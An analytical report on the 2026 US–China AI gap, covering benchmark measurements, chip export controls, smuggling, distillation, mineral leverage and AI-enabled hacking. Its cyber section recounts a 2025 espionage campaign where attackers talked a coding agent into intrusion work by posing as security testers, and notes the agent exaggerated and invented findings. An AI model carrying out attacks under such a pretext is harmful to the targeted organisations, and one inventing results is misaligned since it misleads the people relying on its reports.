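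Epoch AI measures the gap in months by taking the best Chinese model available on a given day and finding the last date when the leading American model was no better. It treats scores within one point of each other as equal. Epoch found an average gap of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a range of four to 14. The 14-month gap dates from May 2024, when a Chinese model first beat GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023. At the end of 2025, no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, released that April.

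With this method, the measured gap grows by a day every day until a new Chinese model shortens it. The estimate can therefore be months longer just before a big Chinese release than just after.

Epoch AI compared open-weight models with closed ones over the first five months of 2026. This roughly compares China with the United States, because nearly all the leading Chinese models were open-weight and the leading American ones were closed. On average, the open models were four months behind if catching up meant that the closed model was not significantly better, and six months behind if it meant scoring higher than the closed model. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

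### What CAISI's eight months means

CAISI (2026) estimated on 1 May that DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had tested by then, was about eight months behind the American frontier. The model performed about as well as GPT-5, which was released in August 2025.

CAISI also uses item response theory, but in a simpler form that gives every task the same slope, so a model's chance of solving a task depends only on the difference between its ability and the task's difficulty. On CAISI's scale, a model 400 points ahead of another has ten times the odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) of solving any task.

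GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. The 460-point difference means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are 10^(460/400), or about 14, times V4 Pro's. If V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 has a 93% chance. If V4 Pro has a 10% chance, GPT-5.5 has a 61% chance.

OpenAI's release of GPT-5.5 on 23 April made the gap much wider. Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February, scored 999, which gave it only about three times V4 Pro's odds.

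### Why a 2.7% gap means little

In 2026, Stanford HAI's AI Index put the US lead at only 2.7%. The figure comes from Arena, a website where users put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. Arena turns the votes into ratings, and the difference between two models' ratings predicts how often users will prefer one to the other.

The leading American model was 39 points ahead of the leading Chinese one on Arena's rating scale. Dividing 39 by a rating of about 1,464 gives 2.7%, but the scale has no natural zero, so the percentage has no clear meaning. If Arena added 1,000 points to every model's rating, its predictions would stay the same, but the percentage gap would fall to 1.6%. The same calculation with CAISI's scores would give a gap of 57.5%.

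The 39-point difference multiplies the American model's odds of winning a vote by 10^(39/400), or 1.25, so users would prefer it about 56% of the time.

That is a small advantage, but it doesn't contradict CAISI. Arena's users compare two answers, often to questions both models can handle, so style can decide the vote. CAISI's tasks have right and wrong results, and many are hard enough for the weaker model to fail.

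### Two months behind or eight

DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* found a similar lag of 2.2 months on the index published by the testing company Artificial Analysis. CAISI estimated a longer lag, and its results on individual tests show why.

| Test | What the model does | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
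|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Solves hacking challenges | 71% | 32% |
| PortBench | Rewrites programs in another language | 78% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Solves abstract puzzles | 79% | 46% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixes faults in software | 81% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Answers hard science questions | 96% | 90% |
| FrontierScience | Works through olympiad and research problems | 79% | 74% |
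| Three mathematics contests | Solves competition problems | 96–100% | 96–97% |

V4 Pro was nearly level in mathematics but far behind on the hacking challenges, the abstract puzzles and PortBench. Those three tests carry half the total weight, because CAISI weights five fields equally and divides each field's weight equally among its tests. The hacking challenges and the abstract puzzles are each the only test in their field, and PortBench is one of two in its field. A score based mostly on mathematics and science would show a much smaller gap.

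PortBench and the ARC-AGI-2 questions that CAISI used are also not public. A developer can tune a model to a public benchmark by training it on similar problems, or the answers may end up in its training data by accident. Either way, the score rises more than the model's general ability. Epoch says evidence suggests that open-weight models do worse than closed models on private tests, plausibly because open-weight developers tune more aggressively to public ones, so its index may understate the gap.

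Outsiders can't check the private benchmarks CAISI used in its evaluation. Doolpa's *NIST CAISI Evaluation Lands* (2026) describes an online discussion in which critics objected to those benchmarks and called the evaluation a "hit piece". The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* adds that CAISI, as a government body, probably has a political agenda. It also notes that CAISI's chart showed the gap between the United States and China widening, while the Artificial Analysis index showed it roughly constant.

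CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond to check that it was running the model properly. There is no sign that it handicapped V4 Pro. Its least reliable result is probably the hacking score, which it estimated from only some of the challenges. The eight-month gap is a reasonable estimate for hard, unfamiliar tasks, while DeepSeek's two-month figure comes from tests DeepSeek selected.

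The measured gap between models can depend heavily on the choice of tests. Artificial Analysis publishes an index that scores models from 0 to 100, using a weighted average of several tests. On 30 April, its *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) gave GPT-5.5 a score of 60 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 a score of 54. By 16 June the company had revised the index, and Artificial Analysis (2026) gave the same models 55 and 43. The gap had doubled from 6 points to 12, although neither model had changed.

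### Kimi K3 and the claim that China had caught up

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* said that "America's commanding lead in advanced AI is gone", because K3 had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's tests of web-page coding. K3 also placed above Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in Arena's general text ranking and cost 40% less. It came third in the world on the Artificial Analysis index.

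Moonshot published results for Kimi K3 on 35 benchmarks. K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, but Fable 5 on only 12. As scaling01 noted, 24 of the 35 tested vision or the ability to work as an agent, and none covered cyber security or handling very long documents. K3 was at the frontier in some skills, including writing the low-level code that makes AI chips run efficiently. But on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it was behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. In government cyber tests it scored 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for leading American models (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

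scaling01 measured K3's lag on two indexes. On the Artificial Analysis index, K3 matched what American models had achieved 1.2 to 1.6 months earlier. On the ECI, using early test results, it was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. The blogger trusts the ECI more, because Artificial Analysis sets the weights by hand and gave 58% of the total to agent work and short coding tasks. Chinese developers had improved fastest on exactly those skills.

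Both of these figures measure how long ago American models were as good as K3. The time China will need to match today's best American model can be much longer. scaling01 estimated that Mythos Preview, launched on 7 April, had an ECI of 161, against about 155.5 for K3. On the trend for Chinese models as a group, they would reach 161 in March 2027, 11 months after Mythos Preview. The trends for Moonshot and Z.ai alone gave a little under nine months. These forecasts are less certain than the backward-looking figures because they assume that past trends continue.

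K3 narrowed the gap. At the end of 2025, the best American model was about 8 points ahead of the best Chinese one on Epoch's scores. The average gap between closed and open models over the next five months was the same. In July, Fable 5 scored 160, only about 4.5 points more than K3, though K3's score was preliminary and could have been off by two or three points.

### The gap from October to December 2026

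American developers soon released new models. By mid-September K3 had dropped from third to ninth on the Artificial Analysis index, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026).

Other measures still showed China closing in. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported that the gap measured by Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research group, averaged 10% to 15% in the year before June 2026, then fell to 9% in May and 6% in June. On 9 October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a new low of about 3%, after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September. Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University told the newspaper that the gap was two to three months, down from two to three years before DeepSeek's breakthrough.

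On 27 October Artificial Analysis introduced version 5 of its index, on which the best Chinese model was 12 points, or about 21%, behind the best American one. Less than three weeks earlier, the reported gap was 3%. The new version had harder tests. According to Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business-news site, Artificial Analysis raised the share of tests with private questions or answers from 45% to 60% and gave complex agent tasks 55% of the weight. In a test of independent scientific research, GPT-6 Astra scored 63% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 13%.

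By 8 December the gap had grown to 18 points. The top ten models all came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. MiniMax-M4, the best Chinese model, was twelfth, behind some of the American companies' second-tier models.

| Date | Index version | Best American score | Best Chinese score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 April | Before 4.1 | 60 (GPT-5.5) | 54 (Kimi K2.6) | 6 |
| 16 June | 4.1 | 60 (Fable 5) | 44 (DeepSeek V4 Pro, MiniMax M3) | 16 |
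| September | 4.3 | 53 (Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra) | 44 (GLM-5.3, Kimi K3) | 9 |
| 27 October | 5 | 58 | 46 | 12 |
| 8 December | 5 | 65 (Fable 5.2) | 47 (MiniMax-M4) | 18 |

The Chinese scores from April to September are for open-weight models only. The September scores come from an Artificial Analysis post that the newsletter The Code reproduced. In June the gap was 12 points without Fable 5, which was unavailable because of the June 2026 order.

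Huxiu contrasts the 18-point gap with one of only 4 points in January, but the index changed several times in between. Only the last two rows of the table use the same version of the index. Between them, American models gained 7 points in six weeks while Chinese models gained 1. A pause in Chinese releases does not fully explain the wider gap, because Z.ai and MiniMax had released new models only days before 8 December.

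The 18 points are hard to convert into months. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* of a lag of up to nine months. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported on 8 December that the gap between open-weight and closed models in cyber-offence had "broadly held" since July, when AISI estimated it at four to seven months. Zhang's figure of two to three months looks too short for December, given what American developers released in November.

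### What public scores leave out

Comparisons of public models can miss months of progress. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview by 24 February, according to scaling01, but the public got nothing comparable until Fable 5 in June. A comparison made in early June would therefore have missed more than three months of American progress. scaling01 suspects that K3 appeared to catch up in July partly because American companies were holding back their best systems.

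Chinese developers may also have unreleased models, and outsiders know less about them. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October but did not publish its weights until November, so a comparison of open-weight models would have left it out for weeks. If American developers hold models back for longer than Chinese developers do, the true gap is wider than the public one. That seems likely for the first half of 2026, but no published measure covers both countries' unreleased models.

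Most capability scores also ignore cost, which limits how many copies of a model a government or company can run. In CAISI's tests, V4 Pro cost less than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of seven benchmarks. On 31 July, just after OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that DeepSeek's V4 Flash still cost about 60% less per task than Luna, which scored one point higher.

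By December an American model could score higher and cost less than a Chinese one. Huxiu reports that GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 at $1.01 a task, while Z.ai's GLM-5.4 scored 42 at $5.08. Huxiu concludes that China's price advantage has almost disappeared, but one expensive Chinese model is weak evidence for that. In early October DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was still the most-used model on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models.

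The gap also mattered more for some tasks than for others. In July, a company that wanted attractive web pages could have chosen K3 and lost nothing, but a government that wanted to find flaws in its networks would have lost a great deal by choosing it.

### A lead that has lasted without growing

The United States has led in AI since 2023, through several generations of American and Chinese models. No Chinese model had taken first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) by July 2026, and even Kimi K3 was more than four months behind.

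The American lead over China did not grow between 2023 and early 2026. Epoch put the average lead at seven months from 2023 to 2025 and four to six months in early 2026, while CAISI found that American models tended to be about eight months ahead. American developers kept releasing better models, which Chinese developers then matched. The lead exceeded a year only before China matched GPT-4, so the 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic wants has little precedent.

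Six weeks on one index is too short to tell whether the widening since October is the start of a change, especially since K3 seemed to show the gap narrowing in July and then slipped to ninth place within two months. The case for a growing lead would be much stronger if the gap were still widening after Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba release their next flagship models.

A steady gap also doesn't mean China could keep up on its own. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) divide Chinese capability into what China produces itself and what it gets from the United States, for example through smuggled chips and distillation. They think it is more useful to ask how large the gap would be if American developers slowed down.

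## Chips, minerals and copied outputs: what sustains or erodes the lead

Chinese developers have stayed within months of American ones even though China makes only a small fraction of the world's AI computing power. They make up some of the shortfall by buying, smuggling or renting American chips, and some by training on the outputs of American models. Washington is trying to close off these sources, but it needs help from allies that make essential parts of the chips, and China can retaliate by withholding minerals.

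### From lithography machines to data centres

Chipmaking depends on lithography machines, which use light to print circuits on silicon wafers. Only ASML makes extreme ultraviolet machines, which print the finest patterns, and the Dutch government does not let it sell them to China. Chinese factories print fine patterns with older machines by exposing the same layer several times, which is slower and spoils more chips. Epoch AI does not expect China to have an advanced machine of its own until after 2030.

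The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the best chips. Its process for Nvidia's newest generation, Rubin, fits about 224 million transistors into a square millimetre. The best process in mass production at SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, fits 113 million. The United States is most exposed at the manufacturing step, because China claims Taiwan and could blockade it. In a blockade, American developers would keep the chips they already had but would get very few new ones. TSMC now makes some Nvidia chips in Arizona, but it starts using its newest processes in Taiwan first.

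An AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside it and supply data fast enough to keep it from idling. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of it, and Micron is the only American producer. The United States restricted sales of HBM to China in December 2024, but Chinese firms had already stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks. Epoch AI expects that stock to run out in 2026, and CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is only starting to produce HBM in quantity. Epoch estimates that Nvidia's usable HBM supply for 2026 is 73 times what Huawei can get from Chinese factories.

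American companies dominate the remaining steps, chip design and data centres. But many of the data centres that Chinese companies rent are in Southeast Asia, so governments there have some influence too.

The US claims legal authority over many foreign products made with American technology, which gives Washington a say over what TSMC and ASML sell. Washington has also relied on persuasion. According to American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*, it has worked with allies since 2022, particularly the Netherlands and Japan, to keep important chipmaking tools out of China. If one of these allies stopped cooperating, China could get at least some of the tools it lacks.

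### Where the compute ratios come from

Anthropic's May paper cites an analysis in which Huawei produces 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% as much in 2027. McGuire calculated these figures in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations in December 2025, by multiplying the number of chips each company would make by the performance in its published plans. The 4% assumes that Nvidia makes 6.75 million chips in 2026 and Huawei makes two million, which is McGuire's high case for Huawei. In the median case, Huawei makes one million chips and the share is under 3%. Anthropic quoted the high-case figure as if it were a forecast.

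Epoch AI reached a similar result by a different method, calculating how many chips Huawei could build with the memory available to it. It estimates that Huawei could build 1.5 million chips in 2026, with the combined computing power of 880,000 H100s (a chip Nvidia began shipping in 2022). Nvidia's 5.9 million chips equal 23 million H100s. Huawei's total computing power would therefore be just under 4% of Nvidia's, or at most 6% if every uncertainty were resolved in Huawei's favor.

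Much of Huawei's output still depends on foreign parts. Of the 1.5 million chips, only 240,000 use Chinese HBM. Another 750,000 use a slower kind of memory that China can make, and about half a million use stockpiled or smuggled HBM. Epoch thinks that with Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

The eleven-to-one ratio is harder to trace. Anthropic attributes it to "one study", which it does not name, and says it would apply if the United States further restricted China's access to American compute. The closest published estimate is in *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (Khan, Burga and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. It puts the American advantage in chips made in 2026 at 21 to 49 times, assuming no exports to China and no smuggling. The higher figure assumes that developers make full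 use of the ability of Nvidia's newer chips to calculate with 4-bit numbers, which is faster but less accurate. The eleven-to-one figure may be lower because it covers all the compute each country can use, including older chips, rather than one year's production.

In testimony in June 2026, Feith used later estimates from the same think tank, which compare American production with Huawei's alone. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* instead counts the chips in each country and finds a much smaller gap, though it adds that the gap in computing power is larger because American chips are better.

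| Estimate | What it compares | Main assumption | American advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| McGuire, high case | Nvidia's and Huawei's 2026 output | Huawei makes 2 million chips | About 25 times |
| McGuire, median case | Nvidia's and Huawei's 2026 output | Huawei makes 1 million chips | More than 33 times |
| Epoch AI | Nvidia's and Huawei's 2026 output | Huawei makes 1.5 million chips, some with foreign memory | About 26 times |
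| Khan and colleagues | American and Chinese compute made in 2026 | No exports or smuggling | 21 to 49 times |
| Khan and colleagues | The same, after exports | Unrestricted sales of Nvidia's H200 | 1.2 to 6.7 times |
| Feith | American and Huawei's 2026 output | Huawei's output equals 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips | 43 to 111 times |
| CSIS | AI chips in each country at the end of 2025 | Every chip counts the same | About 3 times |

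McGuire, Khan and colleagues, and Anthropic all favour strict controls, but Epoch's separate calculation supports their main finding. Comparisons of Nvidia with Huawei leave out both the chips that Google and Amazon make for themselves and those of smaller Chinese designers.

### Why the models are closer than the chips

If compute alone determined how good a model was, China would be further behind. McGuire reports that the compute used for a frontier training run has grown by an average of 4.2 times a year since 2018. At that rate, a developer with an eleventh of the leader's compute would need about 20 months to match the size of the leader's current training run, which is within the 12-to-24-month lead Anthropic hopes for. CAISI measured an eight-month lag, which corresponds to only a 2.6-fold shortfall in compute.

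This calculation is rough because it ignores improvements in algorithms and assumes that each country's largest training run grows in step with its total compute. A government or company could instead put a large share of its chips into one project. Huawei's 2026 output would be enough for several clusters, each equivalent to 100,000 H100s, though that output is tiny next to Nvidia's. American developers also use much of their compute to serve customers. But Chinese developers have had far more compute than Chinese-made chips provide.

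### Licensed, smuggled and rented chips

On 8 December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would allow sales to China of the H200, which has about six times the processing power of the best chip previously allowed. According to IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, these sales are capped at 890,000 chips, which would raise China's total processing power by more than 250% over its projected 2026 level. That percentage depends heavily on the starting point. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so 890,000 of them would add roughly as much processing power as Epoch estimates Huawei will produce in 2026. IAPS's starting figure must be less than half as large.

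U.S. approval did not guarantee deliveries. The Institute for Progress reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in mid-March 2026 the company was restarting H200 production for Chinese customers after Chinese regulators approved the purchases. But Huang has also said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen to zero, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. Licensed sales have probably mattered less than the other routes so far.

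Smuggling has brought in far more. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total compute. That is three-quarters of what Huawei will make in 2026. The 90% confidence range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, because nobody can count undetected shipments. Indictments and press investigations alone account for nearly 300,000.

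In the largest case Anthropic describes, federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. Servers come with the chips already inside. Smugglers can buy them through a company in a third country and send them on, and the chipmaker may never deal with the final user.

Nvidia long maintained that its advanced chips were not reaching China this way. But on 3 December 2026 its CEO, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled". NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that Huang learned in 2024 of a US investigation into whether Megaspeed, a customer based in Singapore, was diverting chips. Nvidia later found that Megaspeed did not want it to inspect some of the chips in its data centres, and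 stopped selling to the company in June 2025. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) adds that Huang maintained Nvidia had complied with export controls. A seller can follow the rules and still lose track of its products. Huang's admission confirms that smuggling happens but doesn't indicate its scale.

Renting chips made smuggling them unnecessary for many purposes. Until November 2026, US controls covered the sale of a chip but not its use over the internet, so a Chinese company could legally train a model on banned chips in Malaysia or Singapore. Anthropic cites a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their flagship models in Southeast Asian data centres. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) estimated in May that renting even a modest share of American cloud capacity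 could be adding more than 60% to China's AI compute. At the December hearing, the Senate Banking Committee's chairman, Tim Scott, called remote access from Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand unacceptable (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

### What Reuters found about distillation

In November 2026 Reuters published a review of more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, corporate disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. Reuters concluded that distillation had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use, with software to automate it and specialist workers to prepare the training material (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026).

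Chinese researchers have used OpenAI's models to help train others. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them with a cheaper OpenAI model. They then trained an Alibaba model further on the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages. In April 2025, Alibaba's own researchers described a more systematic method. They used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate material in languages other than Chinese, then refined and scored the answers before training smaller Qwen models on them. In February 2026, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong and the delivery company Meituan described using GPT-4o to write plans for teams of AI agents, then training a smaller model to organise such teams.

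A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation is appealing because the American model only has to answer a hard question once, and the Chinese team can then reuse the answer in training as often as it likes. But the team still needs chips to train the student model. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

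Beijing encourages distillation without telling companies to copy American models. A manufacturing policy that eight government agencies published in January 2026 supports it as a way to make AI cheaper for factories. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing models. When US officials complained at a meeting in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as standard practice and said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments.

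The documents don't establish how much of China's progress comes from distillation. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers large-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers said that engineering, algorithms, data and model design also mattered. Reuters' published examples involve thousands of answers and mostly small models, but a developer that had collected millions of answers through fake accounts would be unlikely to describe this in a paper. Better evidence comes from what happens to China's progress when American companies make distillation harder.

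### The November 2026 rule and the delays in China

The US government closed much of the route by which Chinese companies rent access to advanced chips on 19 November 2026, when *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, took effect. The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that will provide a significant volume of computing power to companies with headquarters in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. A data centre that later starts serving such customers also needs a licence. Data centres already serving them have until 17 February 2027 to get one or risk losing access to future exports.

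Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, or about 15,800 units, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. A frontier cluster has more than a hundred times as many. A Chinese company can't avoid the limit by splitting its work among linked data centres, because the rule counts their processing performance together.

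The rule separately requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion. US-headquartered companies are exempt from this requirement if they meet reporting requirements. The rule also makes it harder for foreign factories to produce advanced chips for designers in restricted countries. But it exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies, and the bureau will consider licences for serving Chinese customers case by case, so a lenient administration could approve most of those licences.

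A week later, a Reuters story carried by The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), reported the first signs of trouble. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November but was behind schedule. One person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on American developers' improved defences against distillation, and said the new rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all access to overseas computing.

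Suppose Moonshot releases a model every six months, and each is four months behind the American frontier on the day it comes out. Its lag grows to ten months just before the next release and averages seven. If it released a model only once a year, the lag would grow to 16 months and average ten. Slower releases would add about three months to the average lag, and more if the new models were also weaker. Other Chinese developers would fill some of the gap between Moonshot's releases with their own.

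All of this comes from unnamed people, and Moonshot's forecast assumes a complete cut-off, which the rule does not impose. Z.ai's delay is stronger evidence because it had already happened, but only one of the sources connected it with distillation. Z.ai also released GLM-5.4 that week, a much smaller model that the company says matches models about three times its size. Developers who lose chips have a strong reason to make their models more efficient in this way.

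### China's mineral controls

China refines about nine-tenths of the world's rare earths, a group of 17 metals. The lasers and magnets in chipmaking tools contain them, and chip factories polish wafers with some of them. China also produces nearly all the world's gallium, which goes into some specialised chips. Beijing has used this position mainly to bargain over American controls and tariffs.

In April 2025, two days after President Trump announced sweeping tariffs, China began to require export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. Carmakers ran short within weeks, and Ford had to shut a Chicago factory for a week in May. The United States responded with measures that included limits on sales of chip-design software to China. After talks in June, China agreed to speed up the licences, and Washington lifted the software limits in July.

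Much the same happened again that autumn. In late September, Washington extended its trade blacklist to companies at least half owned by those already on it. On 9 October, China announced controls on five more rare earths and claimed authority over foreign goods containing even small amounts of Chinese rare earths, much as the United States does with American technology. Chinese officials were to review sales for advanced chipmaking case by case. Trump and Xi met on 30 October, and both sides suspended these measures for a year. China also suspended its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but kept the April licence requirements. In January 2026, it banned exports to Japan of goods with both civilian and military uses if they could help Japan's armed forces.

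China therefore twice persuaded Washington to give up or postpone a restriction. But the threat did not stop the United States from putting the overseas-computing rule into effect in November 2026, the month the one-year truce was due to end and Trump was expected to meet Xi in Shenzhen. A mineral cut-off would also take time to affect AI. It could delay new chips and tools once stocks ran out, but American developers could keep using their existing data centres. The threat of a cut-off gives other countries a reason to build their own mines and refineries. In July 2025 the Pentagon guaranteed an American rare-earth producer a minimum price for ten years. Mines and refineries take years to build, so China will probably keep this leverage for most of the decade.

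### Whether controls hasten Chinese self-sufficiency

Critics argue that the chip controls protect Huawei from its strongest competitor. A Chinese company that can't buy from Nvidia has to buy from Huawei, which gains money, experience and reports of software faults. Sales figures support part of this argument. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60%* reports that Chinese firms supplied 1.65 million of the 4 million AI chips delivered in China in 2025, while Nvidia's share fell to 55% from a claimed 95% before the controls. Huawei expects its AI-chip revenue to reach about $12 billion in 2026, up from $7.5 billion. Chan describes a Chinese effort to localise nearly every major segment of the supply chain "in the face of U.S.-led export controls".

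Huawei is falling further behind Nvidia in chip speed, even as its share of the Chinese market grows. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* found that the best Western chip was about ten times as fast as the best Chinese one in 2018, but that Nvidia's B200 was only three times as fast as Huawei's 910C. Nvidia's B300 is now nearly seven times as fast as Huawei's Ascend 950, and Epoch expects the gap to reach about 17.5 times in 2027. Software is a problem too. Epoch says DeepSeek could not complete a training run for its R2 model on Huawei chips, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia.

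Defenders of the controls add that Beijing wanted self-sufficiency anyway. Anthropic points out that China launched its main chip programmes years before the controls. Khan and colleagues expect Beijing to use purchasing rules to keep up demand for Chinese chips, whatever exports Washington allows. They also argue that Huawei cannot meet domestic demand, so American chips would add to China's supply rather than replace Huawei's chips.

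The two sides are partly talking about different controls. A ban on selling finished chips gives Huawei customers, which probably speeds up Chinese investment. Restrictions on lithography machines and memory limit what Huawei can make for those customers, and at present the resulting shortages hold it back more than a lack of orders does. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast that SMIC would have enough capacity to stop being the bottleneck, which leaves memory as the main one. Selling H200s would therefore do little to slow Huawei, while letting China buy better chipmaking tools or more high-bandwidth memory could help it a great deal.

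Epoch uses forecasts in which the Chinese memory maker CXMT increases its capacity for high-bandwidth memory from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028. In Epoch's optimistic scenario for 2030, Huawei makes the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s a year, at least 13 times its 2026 output but less than a fifth of what Nvidia will probably make in 2028. Chinese developers would still have much less compute than American ones, but Washington could not cut off their access to Huawei's chips by changing a rule, as it can with the chips they rent.

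## Whether a lead gives an advantage in cyber-offence

Finding software flaws takes computing time but no factories, so a lead in AI should bring an advantage in hacking sooner than in most other fields. In tests during 2026, the best American models were much better at attacking computer networks than the best Chinese ones. But the real attacks that governments described that autumn relied largely on cheap, widely available tools. In nearly all of those that British officials saw, the attackers exploited weaknesses the victims could have fixed.

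### How a better model changes an intrusion

An attacker usually learns which systems a target runs, finds a weakness in one, gets in, moves on to more valuable systems, and copies or damages what is there. Until 2025, according to Woodward and Rogoyski, attackers mostly used language models to help with parts of this work, such as writing convincing emails or researching targets. AI agents can now carry out most of an attack themselves.

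AI agents work faster than people and don't get tired. They can search a whole network for mistakes and change their approach within seconds when an attempt fails. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has warned that attackers could now find in minutes a forgotten digital key that might once have gone unnoticed for years (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

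Agents also let an attacker try more targets. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, an attacker who tries 30 targets has a 79% chance of getting into at least one, and one who tries 1,000 can expect about 50 successes. A shortage of skilled hackers used to be the main limit on the number of attempts, but agents let people with much less skill run many attempts at once.

A criminal who will rob any company can make up for a weaker model by attacking more companies, if the weaker model is cheaper to run. For example, a model with a 2% chance of success against each of 5,000 targets can be expected to succeed 100 times, while a better but more expensive model with a 5% chance against each of 1,000 targets can be expected to succeed 50 times. A spy who wants the files of one particular ministry can't switch to other targets, so a lead in AI should be worth more to intelligence services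 and armed forces than to criminals.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using its coding agent to spy on about 30 organisations in technology, finance, chemicals and government. The company was highly confident that the Chinese state sponsored the group. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the hackers tricked the agent by presenting the work as defensive security testing. The agent then did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work, from finding weaknesses to sorting the stolen data. People stepped in at only a few decision points.

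The hackers got into only a small number of the targets. Their tools were simple and mostly open-source. The new element was how much of the work one system could coordinate. The agent exaggerated its findings and invented some results, so the hackers had to check its work.

The campaign complicates the case that a national lead helps in cyber-offence, because hackers working for China used an American model. An attacker doesn't need its own country to have the best model if it can open an account with the company that makes it. But the group was using a service that Anthropic could monitor, which is how the company caught it. Hackers running an open-weight model on their own machines would have avoided this monitoring, but they would have had to use a weaker model.

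### What the Kimi K3 test measured

British and American government testers compared Kimi K3 with the best American models in July 2026, a week after its release. Their report, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), covers two tests. (AISI, the AI Security Institute, is CAISI's British counterpart.)

ExploitBench, developed at Carnegie Mellon University, tests how far an AI model can get in turning a known software flaw into a working attack. It contains 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs from web pages, and the model gets credit for each stage it reaches. The last stage, arbitrary code execution, lets an attacker run any program on the target.

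The other test, The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 computers. A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model starts with some access to the network and has to do the rest alone.

| Result | Best American models | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 76% | 32% | 24% |
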